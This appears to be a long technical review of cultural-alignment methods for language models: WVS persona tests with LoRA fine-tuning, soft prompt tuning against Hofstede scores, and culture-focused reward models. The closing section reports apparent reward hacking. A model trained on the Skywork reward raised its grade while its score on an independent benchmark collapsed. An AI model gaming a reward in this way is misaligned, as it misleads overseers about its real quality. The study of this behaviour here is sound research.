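Distances for different countries are hard to compare, however, because some populations are easier to match. Since half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, a model that always answers 1 for China would be only about 0.20 away from the country as a whole. For Slovakia, the best constant answer is 7, with a distance of about 0.29, based on the Slovak answers listed in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of survey data. Czolgowski and Iyasele make the same point and do not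 take the low Chinese distances as a sign that Bielik or Gemma understands China.

Comparing models within a country is safer. Bielik is the closest of the three in every country, but its lead over Gemma is 0.057 for Slovakia and only 0.005 for the United States. This is consistent with a weak home advantage, although such a small difference between two models could have many causes. Qwen shows no sign of one, since it gave answers of about 7 or 8 to most personas, including the Chinese ones.

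The paper's description of Gemma also conflicts with its table. It says the model answers 7 for nearly every persona regardless of country, but a model that did so would be at least 0.47 away from the Chinese respondents, and the table gives 0.199. Either Gemma gave Chinese personas much lower answers, or the table is wrong and Gemma fits Americans best, which would leave only two of the three counterexamples to home advantage.

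Bielik's result for Poland is based on Slovak data, because Poland did not take part in the seventh wave of the WVS. Recent Polish data were available in GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which combines the WVS with its European counterpart. The substitution could matter a great deal for this question. In IHSN's *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6* (2021), the Polish mean was 7.9. A gap of 1.5 points between two populations means a distance of at least 0.17 between them, which is more than the difference between Bielik's best and worst countries. Poles may have become less religious since 2012, but the Slovak figures can't show how well Bielik fits them. *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Polish texts made up 54% of the documents in the model's main training, so Bielik would be a good model to test against Polish data.

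Larger studies give stronger reasons to doubt that models favour their own countries. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire on moral values and 19 WVS questions on what is morally justifiable. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards Americans, but the difference was only about a tenth of the lean itself. The moral questionnaire showed no detectable difference between the Chinese and American models. Asking in Chinese or assigning a Chinese persona reduced the lean only a little.

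Results for individual Chinese models vary with the test. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), DeepSeek's models were the furthest from China's national value scores, by more than 40 points per dimension on average. But *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that a Qwen model, prompted in Chinese, closely matched Chinese values on every one of Hofstede's dimensions. Qwen3-4B's result on the God question therefore does not represent Chinese models in general, or even Qwen models, but it shows that developers cannot assume a model fits a country's values just because it was developed there.

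### Choosing the five worst personas

Choosing the five groups with the largest distances for training would tend to select mostly small groups whose figures are unreliable. Some personas represent more than 300 survey respondents and others about ten, and ten people can easily give unusual answers by chance.

To avoid this, Czolgowski and Iyasele put a confidence interval around each distance. They draw a new sample of the same size from a persona's real respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the distance. They repeat this 1,000 times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining interval is about 0.30 wide for the smallest groups and less than 0.05 for the largest. They then rank the personas by the lower end of their intervals.

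If one persona has a distance of 0.45 (interval 0.30 to 0.60) and another has a distance of 0.37 (interval 0.34 to 0.39), the method picks the second because the lower end of its interval is higher. A small group can therefore be very badly represented and still miss the list because the survey reached few of its members, even though it may be among the groups most in need of attention.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, show how much chance can affect results when researchers choose the option with the best worst-group score. They compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments. The best one raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 1.9 percentage points, but if none of the 36 had been better than the original, the highest-scoring one would still have gained 2.7 points on average by chance. Czolgowski and Iyasele's results are less exposed to this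 problem because they fixed their five targets before training. They also compared the model with the same respondents before and after training, so an unusual sample of people cannot by itself produce an improvement.

### The training data

All five of Bielik's worst personas were American, and four of them were men. Bielik typically erred by answering in the middle of the scale. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it answered 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of the real respondents answered 10. Qwen's five worst personas were all Chinese men, three of them aged 65 or over. Czolgowski and Iyasele did not fine-tune Gemma because they could not access its weights through the software they ran it on.

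Each training example gives the persona's details and a WVS question, with the group's majority answer as the desired response. Czolgowski and Iyasele left out every question on religion, including the God question, so any improvement on those questions would have to carry over from answers about politics, the economy, family and social norms. The training set had 1,180 examples for Bielik (236 questions for each of five personas) and 1,003 for Qwen, because the survey asked fewer of the questions in China. They trained both models with LoRA, going through the data three times, which took 13.6 minutes for Bielik and 4.9 minutes for Qwen on a single graphics processor.

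### Where the error went

Bielik improved on all five targets, by 14.2% to 20.8%, with an average of 16.8%. Qwen got worse on four of its five targets and stayed about the same on the fifth, making it 13.9% worse on average. The next table gives the average distances for all personas. The figures for groups outside the targets are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's country averages and reported changes.

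| Model and personas | Distance before | Distance after | Personas better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 5 American targets | 0.342 | 0.284 | 5 / 0 |
| Bielik, 12 other Americans | 0.266 | 0.274 | 6 / 6 |
| Bielik, 23 Slovaks | 0.249 | 0.217 | 20 / 3 |
| Bielik, 23 Chinese | 0.173 | 0.250 | 3 / 20 |
| Qwen, 5 Chinese targets | 0.578 | 0.659 | 1 / 4 |
| Qwen, 18 other Chinese | 0.397 | 0.482 | 2 / 16 |
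| Qwen, 23 Slovaks | 0.286 | 0.285 | 9 / 10 |
| Qwen, 17 Americans | 0.348 | 0.301 | 15 / 1 |

Bielik's error rose by an average of 50.2% for Chinese personas and fell by an average of 10.4% for Slovak ones. The worst case was Chinese men over 65 with little education, whose distance rose from about 0.125 to 0.439. Bielik's five worst personas were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards, and four of those five were over 65. The highest distance rose from 0.365 to 0.439, so the model ended up worse by the standard used for the selection.

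The overall test does not show this. Across the 58 personas outside the targets, Bielik's average distance rose by 0.019, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.325 after correction for multiple tests). That average combines 20 Chinese personas that got worse with 20 Slovak ones that got better. The gain on the five targets was significant (p = 0.002), but that test treats five similar groups in one trained model as if they were independent. It also does not show whether a second training run would give the same result.

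Czolgowski and Iyasele describe the outcome as a redistribution of bias. That is slightly too favorable for Bielik, because the average distance across all 63 personas, counted equally, rose from about 0.232 to 0.245. The average fell by only 0.011 for American personas and rose by 0.077 for Chinese ones. American personas still have the highest average distance of the three countries after training, although the five worst personas are now Chinese.

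In other settings too, a different group can become the worst. When Marchenko and Somov tested prompts for detecting toxic comments in six languages, one prompt improved accuracy for Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. The worst-language score rose by only 2.4 points, because German now had the lowest accuracy. German's decline was small enough to be due to chance, so the worst-group score understated a real gain for Amharic. In Bielik's case, however, the new worst groups had suffered real harm. A single worst-group score doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to report results for every group.

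### What moved the answers

Czolgowski and Iyasele argue that LoRA taught Bielik one general correction, which was to answer higher for every persona. Americans and Slovaks are fairly religious and Bielik had been answering too low for them, so the change mostly helped. It made the answers for Chinese personas worse, because low answers were right for them. The damage also tended to be larger where a country's mean was further from the American one (a correlation of 0.57), but this compares the means of only three countries.

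The direction fits, but the shift cannot have been equally large for everyone. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance rose by 0.314, so Bielik's answers must have moved by at least 2.8 points on the ten-point scale. For the average Chinese persona, the minimum shift is 0.7 points. Perhaps training weakened the influence of the country in the prompt, since every example named the United States, while the model still associated old age with religion. Czolgowski and Iyasele did not test this.

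The paper's explanation of Qwen's behavior contradicts its own results. The discussion section says that training on secular Chinese personas pushed Qwen's answers down, and that this worked for Americans but failed for the Chinese targets. It attributes the failure to "RLHF resistance" (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's ratings of answers). But the results show Qwen's answers for its worst persona moving up, with the distance growing from 0.637 to 0.723. Qwen's answers were already far above those of most Chinese respondents, so moving them down would have reduced the distance. An upward shift also explains the American improvement, because so many Americans answer 10. The results can therefore be explained without assuming that anything resisted the training.

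If that is right, both models' answers rose, although Bielik was trained on American answers and Qwen on Chinese ones. This casts some doubt on the claim that Bielik learned transferable American attitudes. Some of the change might come from training on majority survey answers from any country. Czolgowski and Iyasele could check by training Bielik on the Chinese examples and Qwen on the American ones. If Bielik's answers rose again, American values could not explain that rise.

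They also suggest that Qwen, with 4 billion parameters against Bielik's 11 billion, was too small to absorb the training. Size may well matter, and they acknowledge that Qwen also had fewer examples and started with larger errors. But Qwen did learn its training answers, with a final error of 0.36 on them, slightly lower than Bielik's 0.39. It failed to carry them over to religion in the right direction.

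The paper also conjectures that human feedback is why Qwen gave high answers in the first place. On this account, people who rate answers find a moderately religious reply safer than a dismissive one, and training on their ratings led the model to give the replies they prefer. Czolgowski and Iyasele did not compare Qwen with a version from before this stage of training, and three other sources make the conjecture less likely.

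According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba did most of the small Qwen3 models' later training by having them imitate larger models, so human ratings could have influenced the 4B model only indirectly. The report predates the exact version tested here, whose training may have differed. Ociepa and colleagues describe training Bielik with DPO on more than 114,000 examples and then with reinforcement learning, but the model still gave low answers to Chinese personas. Preference training alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

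The third source, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), is an experiment that tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a 4B Qwen, through each stage of later training. Supervised fine-tuning largely set these opinions, often very early on. On immigration, one set of example conversations raised a Llama model's share of neutral replies by 38 percentage points, while another set left that share almost unchanged and made support more common. Preference training afterwards rarely changed the models' opinions much, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually express similar values. It did change them when Bhatia and colleagues made the two answers differ clearly in values. So ratings could in principle have made Qwen more religious, but the example answers it learned from are a likelier cause.

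These results all come from one question about religion, asked with one prompt. The God question was a sensible choice because it reveals large differences between countries, but those differences may also exaggerate the side effects. On a question that people in China and the United States answer similarly, a shift that helped one country would help the other too. Czolgowski and Iyasele propose repeating the test with dozens of questions and at least ten countries.

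### Protecting the other groups

They also propose adding a penalty to the training whenever the model gets worse for groups outside the targets. The details matter here. If the penalty depended on the average over those groups, Slovak gains would offset Chinese losses, just as they did in the significance test. The penalty has to count each group's losses separately and give no credit for gains elsewhere. One way to write this is

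L = L_target + λ × Σ_g max(0, W_g − W_g⁰)

L_target is the ordinary training error on the target personas, W_g is the model's current distance from group g, and W_g⁰ is that distance before training. A group adds to the penalty only when its distance is greater than it was before training, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Training would have to calculate the distance from the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, because a count of 100 sampled answers doesn't show in which direction to adjust the weights. The penalty would not protect countries left out of it, and researchers would need survey answers from every group it includes. They would also have to keep the final test questions out of the penalty.

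Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe a similar method in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. It trains on preference pairs from all groups at once, with the group named in the prompt, and minimises the model's error on whichever group it handles worst. (The method is abbreviated to GRPO but is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation.) Each group has a weight that grows when the model makes large errors on that group's examples, and a larger weight makes those examples change the model more. On data about opinions in different countries, the method improved results for the worst-off groups and reduced the imbalance between groups. Applied to Bielik, it would give elderly Chinese personas more weight as soon as they became the worst-represented group.

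A fine-tuning rule based only on the worst-represented group would not necessarily protect the Chinese personas as a whole. Their average distance rose from 0.173 to 0.250, but this is still lower than the American average, so the rule would allow much of that increase. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between the two aims.

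A developer could instead use the separate adapters from the previous section and switch on the American one only for American users. That would avoid affecting the Chinese and Slovak personas, but it wouldn't help the 12 American personas outside the targets, half of which got worse. Even an adapter for a single country therefore needs training data from more than that country's five worst-represented groups.

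## Optimising a survey score directly with soft prompts

Czolgowski and Iyasele used a survey score to choose their training examples, then used ordinary fine-tuning on desired answers. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) made the score itself the training objective. They kept the models' weights fixed and searched for a *soft prompt*, a short block of numbers placed in front of the text, that brings a model's survey answers closer to a country's published scores. This reduced the error on those scores by about half on average. Results on other tests were mixed, and there are good reasons to doubt that the scores suit this use.

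### Hofstede's six dimensions

The target scores come from Geert Hofstede, who compared the answers of IBM employees in different countries around 1970. He described the differences using a few dimensions, now six, and countries score roughly 0 to 100 on each. Researchers can compute scores for new groups with the Values Survey Module, which has four questions per dimension. The definitions in the table follow *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021), and the questions come from Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013).

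| Dimension | Meaning of a high score | One of its four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People with little power expect and accept inequality | How often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate families | How important is job security? |
| Masculinity | Society prefers achievement, assertiveness and material rewards | How important is recognition for good performance? |
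| Uncertainty avoidance | Uncertain situations make people uncomfortable | How is your health these days? |
| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and education to prepare for the future | How proud are you to be a citizen of your country? |
| Indulgence | Society lets people enjoy life freely | Are you a happy person? |

All answers run from 1 to 5. If m₇ is a group's average answer to question 7, and so on, the power distance index is

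PDI = 35 × (m₇ − m₂) + 25 × (m₂₀ − m₂₃) + C

Question 7 asks how important it is to be consulted by one's boss, and question 2 asks how important it is to have a boss one can respect. For both, 1 is the most important. Question 20 asks about fear of contradicting the boss, and question 23 asks whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses. C is a constant that shifts the scores into a convenient range.

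Suppose a model answers 2 to questions 7 and 2, and 3 to questions 20 and 23. Both differences are zero, so its index is C. If it then rates being consulted as 3 instead of 2, the index rises by 35 points. That is nearly as large as the gap between the United States (40) and India (77) in the table in LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory*. Two populations can differ by about as much (36 points) when their average answers differ by only 0.3 on each of the four questions.

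The formula is meant for averages over many people, but Masoud and colleagues collect one answer per question and treat it as the national average. The untuned model's scores were extreme, and they suggest that it may exaggerate cultural traits. But whole-number answers would often produce extreme scores anyway, since they can put the power distance index anywhere from 240 points below the constant C to 240 above it.

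### Why ordinary training gets stuck

Fine-tuning normally relies on gradients. For each trainable number, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the number accordingly. This doesn't work here because a slight change usually leaves all 24 of the model's chosen answers the same. The error stays constant until an answer flips, and then it jumps. Supervised fine-tuning can't be used either, because the published scores don't specify a correct answer to any single question.

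Masoud and colleagues call the objective inherently non-differentiable, which seems too strong. As with the penalty in the previous section, training could use the probabilities of the possible answers instead of the chosen answers. If 2 and 3 each have a probability of 50%, the average answer is 2.5, and a weighted sum of such averages is differentiable. This would also treat the model as a population with a spread of answers, which is closer to what the formula assumes. The paper's baselines do not include this alternative.

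### The evolutionary search

A language model converts each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt consists of extra lists of the same length that need not correspond to any word. Masoud and colleagues used ten extra lists. The larger LLaMA model they tested has 4,096 numbers per list, so its soft prompt has 40,960 numbers to set. Developers can switch cultures by swapping one soft prompt for another.

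To set the numbers without gradients, they used *differential evolution*, which improves a group of candidates by combining them and keeping the better ones. They used seven candidates. For China, these started from the words "answer", "China", "culture", "individualistic", "values", "solution" and "collectivistic". The program first scores every candidate by placing it before each of the 24 questions, calculating the six indices from the model's answers and averaging their absolute distances from the published scores. A round then goes as follows for each candidate x:

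1. The program picks two other candidates, b and c, at random and forms a mutant, v = x + 0.9 × (x_best − x + b − c), where x_best is the candidate with the lowest error so far. If one of the numbers is 0.2 in x, 0.6 in x_best, 0.5 in b and 0.4 in c, the mutant gets 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65.
2. It builds a trial prompt that takes each number from the mutant with a probability of 90% and from x otherwise.
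3. The model answers the 24 questions again with the trial prompt in place, and the program calculates the new error.
4. If the error is lower, the trial prompt replaces x. Otherwise x stays.

Fifty rounds of seven candidates each means about 350 trials, which is very few for a search over 40,960 numbers. This may be why longer soft prompts did not help. For China, the error was 15.3 with ten lists and 20.0 with 80. Fifteen other combinations of settings gave errors between 13.7 and 21.1 with no clear pattern, and four gave exactly 19.99. All runs used the same random seed, so the paper doesn't show how much the results depend on chance.

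### Results

The experiments covered Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India, with four small models. One baseline gave the model only a persona from the country. The other added two sentences about the culture. For Saudi Arabia, for example, these said that families matter in decisions and that hospitality is important. Each cell in the table gives the results for the persona baseline, the two-sentence baseline and the soft prompt, in that order, averaged over the four countries. CulturalBench is a test of cultural knowledge.

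| Model | Error on Hofstede's scores (lower is better) | Error on the WVS (lower is better) | CulturalBench accuracy, % (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23.4 / 20.0 / 10.5 | 5.5 / 4.8 / 5.8 | 66.6 / 65.5 / 61.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 28.3 / 30.8 / 11.3 | 5.9 / 4.0 / 5.6 | 61.8 / 66.3 / 60.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2 / 18.2 / 11.6 | 8.5 / 4.4 / 3.4 | 69.9 / 73.1 / 64.8 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 19.2 / 18.2 / 12.0 | 8.5 / 7.3 / 5.2 | 24.9 / 13.0 / 45.6 |

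In the paper's final table, the India row for the larger LLaMA model repeats two of the three results for China, presumably by mistake. These averages therefore use the India figures from an earlier version.

The first column shows a large improvement. The best result was for the United States, where the larger LLaMA model's error fell from 21.9 to 2.9. But this is a training error, because the search used the same 24 questions. Suspiciously, four of the eight untuned results for China, from three different models, are exactly 26.24. Different models are unlikely to agree so precisely unless each gave the same number to every question, which puts each index at its constant. If so, part of the improvement comes from getting the models to vary their answers at all. For India, the same reasoning suggests that a model with one fixed answer has an error of 11.8. With soft prompts, three models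 had errors of 8.0 to 11.0, but Mistral's rose from 11.6 to 15.7.

On the WVS, which the search did not use, soft prompts clearly helped Mistral and DeepSeek. They barely helped the two LLaMA models, which did better with the two sentences. Cultural knowledge declined in every model except DeepSeek, which had started so low that it may mainly have learned to give usable answers. The CulturalBench figures are also rough. A Saudi score of 52.94% is 9 out of 17, so the Saudi part probably has only 17 questions, each worth about 6 points.

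### Many answers, one profile

A model that answers 1 to all 24 questions gets the same six scores as a model that always answers 5, because each index depends only on differences between answers. This is useful in surveys of people, since some groups may simply prefer higher numbers, but in training it means that very different sets of answers can get the same score. The power distance index uses four questions with five options each, which allow 625 answer patterns but only 73 index values, and 25 of the patterns give a value of exactly C. About 830 million sets of answers to the full survey produce the same six scores as always answering 3.

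The search stops at the first suitable set of answers it finds, whether or not people in the country would give them. It can also raise a score through answers unrelated to what the dimension is named after. For example, each step towards worse health in the model's answers adds 40 points to its uncertainty avoidance score. A model has no health, and changing this answer is unlikely to make its advice on a risky investment more cautious.

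### From survey scores to conversation

Masoud and colleagues also tested open-ended answers. Three OpenAI models compared replies from each tuned model with replies from its base version and chose the more culturally appropriate one by majority vote. On average, the tuned model won 54% of comparisons and lost 28%, and it won more often than it lost in 13 of the 16 pairings of model and country. This is the best evidence that soft prompts affect more than survey answers. However, nobody from the four countries judged the replies, and the study did not compare the tuned models' replies with those produced using the two-sentence prompt.

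The published sample replies are less encouraging. When asked who it is, the Saudi version says it was born in Mecca and descends from the Prophet Muhammad. The American version prefers restraint and the Chinese version prefers indulgence, although Hofstede's scores rank the United States far above China on indulgence. The paper notes that the replies stay consistent when the options swap places. This is true for three countries, but the Indian version chooses the first option both times, so it calls itself individualistic in one reply and collectivistic in the other. These few samples can't show how common such replies are, but they do show that a soft prompt can teach a model to play a citizen of a country, which is different from teaching it to be a useful assistant to that citizen.

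Other studies also found a loose connection between survey answers and behaviour. *Knowing But Not Doing* reports only limited agreement between the values ten models endorsed and those they expressed in concrete decisions, with a similar gap among its 47 human participants. The paper also cites work by Kharchenko and colleagues in which models could tell opposing values apart but failed to follow a country's dominant norms in their output. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), models' value preferences were inconsistent across use cases. A better survey profile is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in conversation, and the profile itself may not mean much.

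### Disputes over Hofstede's scores

Critics object that Hofstede generalised from the employees of one company, IBM, to whole nations, ignored variety within countries and relied on old data. Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that nations are imperfect units but usually the only ones available. He argued that IBM's staff suited the purpose because they did similar jobs for the same employer everywhere, which left nationality as the main difference. He also counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and other data. As the title suggests, he regarded the dimensions as constructs, worth keeping only as long as they help to explain and predict behaviour.

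A more serious objection to soft prompt tuning is that the current questionnaire may not measure cultural dimensions reliably. Gerlach and Eriksson used its questions on three dimensions in a survey of 22,863 people in 57 countries. Answers to the four questions for each dimension should rise and fall together across countries, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.70. Alpha was 0.04 for individualism, −0.71 for power distance and 0.31 for indulgence. The resulting country scores correlated only weakly with the published ones (0.17 to 0.28). Most participants were students, but results for a more uniform group of young women were little better, and the samples did reproduce national differences on another set of values from the WVS.

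Hofstede had answered similar findings about an earlier version by blaming poorly matched samples and arguing that scores with established validity must also be reliable. A meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues partly supports him, since replications agreed fairly well with his original scores, although less so over time. But many of those replications used other questionnaires, and Gerlach and Eriksson add that failed replications may have gone unpublished. For the 2013 questionnaire, Gerlach and Eriksson's evidence seems stronger. It implies that real Americans' scores on the questionnaire might well differ from the published American scores by more than the tuned LLaMA model's 2.9 points.

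Even if Hofstede's defence is correct, it would not cover this use. In 2013, he criticised two researchers who had expected the scores of Arab students in Sharjah to match his own. He wrote that new groups usually reproduce the differences between countries, but not the scores themselves. Accordingly, the *Values Survey Module* page on Geert Hofstede's website rules out using the questionnaire for a single country or an individual. The published scores can also change. A 2023 revision significantly lowered the American score for individualism, according to The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions*.

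A better objective would compare two countries. If d_A and d_B are the model's scores on one dimension when tuned for countries A and B, and t_A and t_B are the published scores, the error for that dimension would be

|(d_A − d_B) − (t_A − t_B)|

The arbitrary constant C then cancels out. This would not repair the questionnaire, but it would at least use the scores as Hofstede intended.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison without any tuning. It gave matched Saudi and American personas to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. JEV's answers moved in the direction of the published difference between the two countries, by 87% of its size in English and 62% in Arabic. But the remaining discrepancy was about 60% of the published difference in both languages, mostly because the model reversed the difference in long-term orientation.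 The persona's age changed the profile about as much as its nationality did, so a soft prompt tuned for "Saudi Arabia" could reach its target partly by making the model answer like someone older or younger.

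## Reward models for culturally appropriate answers

Survey scores can only be used to grade answers chosen from numbered options, but most people ask a chatbot for advice in their own words. Training on open-ended answers requires a reward model or another grader that can score free text. In most of this work, the grader is a language model. Some of these graders have clearly improved the models trained with them, while others have made the models much worse.

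### Checking an answer against a list of facts

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CulFiT*, grade an answer by splitting it into *knowledge units*, which are single statements that a model can check one at a time. They started from three existing collections of statements about cultures. A language model combined related statements into paragraphs, wrote a question about each paragraph, and wrote a reference answer based on it. The model they wanted to train (Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B) then answered the same question. *Precision* is the share of its units that match something in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's units that appear in its answer. The grade is the F1 score, which combines the two:

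F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One of the paper's examples concerns the meaning of eggs in China. The reference includes the units that eggs symbolise fertility and new life, represent blessings, and play a part in many areas of Chinese life. The model's answer covered only fertility and new life. If these three units were the whole reference and the answer also contained one unmatched unit, precision would be 1/2, recall 1/3 and F1 0.40.

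However, the method adds three units to every answer: the cultural group, the topic and the group's main language. If all three match, precision rises to 4/5, recall to 4/6 and F1 to 0.73. Feng and colleagues included these units because they are easy to verify and make the grades steadier, but in a short answer they can hide most of what is missing.

The grader also writes a critique that says which reference units the answer contains, omits or contradicts. It can mislabel units. In the egg example, it labelled the third unit "contradictory", although the answer had only omitted it. In the first stage of training, the model receives the question, its own answer and the critique, and learns to produce the reference answer. There were 25,344 such examples in English and 20,140 in other languages, which a model translated and then checked by translating them back. The second stage is DPO on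 16,334 pairs of answers, selected only where the F1 was below 0.7. Including answers with higher grades made the results worse, perhaps because the two answers in a pair then differed too little.

On the project's own test of 1,104 questions, Llama's F1 rose from 64.5 to 72.9, about the same as GPT-4o's 72.8. It reached 68.6 without the critiques and 70.8 with only English critiques. Most of the gain came from precision, which rose by 12 points, while recall rose by 2. So the model mainly learned to leave out statements that the reference doesn't contain. On CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test by other researchers, Llama improved from 66.5% to 73.1%, well below GPT-4o's 84.1%.

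The grade measures agreement with a reference answer, which is not always the same as being right. One question asks how kin selection (the evolutionary tendency to help close relatives) influences altruism in France. The untuned Llama answered that little research looks at France specifically, and scored 0.31. The tuned model confidently described the general theory as applied to French people, and scored 0.89. But according to the reference, the tendency holds across cultures, so the reference contains nothing particularly French. The untuned model's cautious answer was reasonable, and training on this grade would discourage answers like it.

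### A reward model for unstated norms

Knowing facts about a culture is different from acting appropriately in it. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for situations in which a social norm matters but nobody mentions it. They collected 1,629 norms for 19 cultures from three benchmarks. GPT-5.5 then wrote up to three short scenarios for each norm, each ending with a question about what the main character should do.

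To check each scenario, one instance of GPT-5.5 answered it without being shown the norm, and another judged whether the answer was appropriate, whether it identified the norm from clues in the story, and whether the story gave the norm away. If a scenario failed, further instances revised it or advised on a better answer, for up to five rounds. This procedure favours norms that GPT-5.5 can infer, but only ten norms dropped out entirely. Of the 4,430 finished scenarios, 3,521 were used for training and 222 became a test set, *NormCompass*.

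The training of the reward model has three steps:

1. Ten language models of very different quality answer the scenarios, and further prompts produce deliberately better and worse answers.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol reads each answer together with the norm and grades it from 1 (clearly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate).
3. Two answers to the same scenario with different grades form a pair, with up to eight pairs per scenario. The reward model learns to give the better answer the higher score.

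The reward model itself is a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, whose last layer returns a single number. It receives the culture, scenario, question and answer, but not the norm, so it has to learn the norms from the pairs. If r₁ is its score for the better answer and r₂ its score for the worse one, the probability it assigns to the correct ranking is

P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

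Training minimises −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model assigns to the better answer being preferred. If the better answer scores 2 points higher than the other, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, P is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the raw scores have no natural zero or scale.

Yuan and colleagues therefore rescaled them before using them in reinforcement learning. On 2,566 validation answers, the median raw score m was −2.08. They measured the spread s by dividing the distance between the upper and lower quartiles by 1.349, which for a bell curve gives the standard deviation but is much less sensitive to outliers. Here s was 6.89. The rescaled reward is

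R = σ((r − m) / s)

A raw score of −2.08 becomes 0.50, a score of 1.79 becomes 0.64 and an extreme score of 20 becomes 0.96.

GRPO here compares eight answers to each scenario. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a reward of 0.7, an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the advantage is +2. This calculation would cancel out any rescaling that only shifted or stretched the scores. The formula above still matters because its curve limits the influence of extreme scores and because it puts the reward on the same scale as a second reward.

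That second reward is for *norm grounding*. The model has to write a short explanation with its answer. A separate classifier, which does receive the norm, estimates the probability p that the explanation is based on that norm. The total reward is R + λp, and λ values of about 0.1 to 0.2 worked well. With λ = 0.2, raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.16, about as much as moving a raw score from the median to the upper quartile. Answers in the wrong format get a fixed reward of −5.

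### Results, and how training can exploit a reward

The next table shows the results of GRPO with four rewards. NormCompass grades run from 1 to 5. CultureForest, a benchmark by some of the same researchers, uses a separate model to check each answer against three norms. CulShield consists of yes-or-no questions about cultural knowledge. Skywork is a general reward model. CuSiR rewards cultural fit, social fit and politeness, and Yuan and colleagues re-created it with a Llama judge.

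| Model and test | Untuned | Skywork | CuSiR | CRISP | CRISP and norm grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, NormCompass | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.08 | 3.69 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-4B, CultureForest | 56.18 | 23.96 | 24.52 | 57.60 | 60.28 |
| Qwen3-4B, CulShield | 73.07 | 76.66 | 69.53 | 80.19 | 77.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, NormCompass | 3.71 | 3.60 | 3.59 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| Qwen3-8B, CultureForest | 60.07 | 29.39 | 26.13 | 60.08 | 58.75 |
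| Qwen3-8B, CulShield | 69.59 | 72.42 | 67.86 | 74.09 | 74.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, NormCompass | 2.29 | 2.77 | 2.16 | 3.02 | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, CultureForest | 39.93 | 31.92 | 20.99 | 51.79 | 53.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, CulShield | 55.83 | 61.77 | 53.43 | 60.47 | 57.24 |

CRISP's reward improved every model on NormCompass. However, GPT-5.6 Sol graded both the training answers and the test answers, so part of the gain may be specific to that model's grading. On CultureForest, which uses a different grader, the same reward added 1.4 points for Qwen3-4B, nothing for Qwen3-8B and 11.9 for the DeepSeek model. Some of the DeepSeek model's gain came from better formatting. Its NormCompass grade rose by 0.73 across all answers, but by 0.42 among validly formatted ones.

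Norm grounding usually improved open-ended answers but lowered the knowledge scores of two models. Its small loss on CultureForest with Qwen3-8B comes from invalid formatting. Yuan and colleagues also sorted the scenarios by how well the untuned models' explanations had identified the norm. Where the explanation had missed the norm, the average grade rose from 2.29 to 3.17 with CRISP's reward and to 3.26 with norm grounding added. Where the explanation had clearly identified it, the grade fell from 4.77 to 4.44, or to 4.63 with norm grounding. Part of this pattern would appear without any training, because the sorting relied on one answer per scenario and an unusually good or bad answer tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

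After training with Skywork as the reward model, Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its CultureForest score, while its NormCompass grade went up. Formatting doesn't explain the drop, since the score for valid answers alone was 24.29. The likely cause is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high grades without doing what the grades are meant to measure. An experiment without training supports this explanation. Yuan and colleagues had several models write 16 answers to each question and used Skywork to pick the best. The picked answers scored 55.4 on CultureForest, against 56.9 for random picks. Skywork was only slightly worse than chance at choosing among ordinary answers, but training pushes a model towards whatever the reward model overrates, which can lower the score much further. The paper doesn't report what the answers looked like after training, so reward hacking remains an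 inference.

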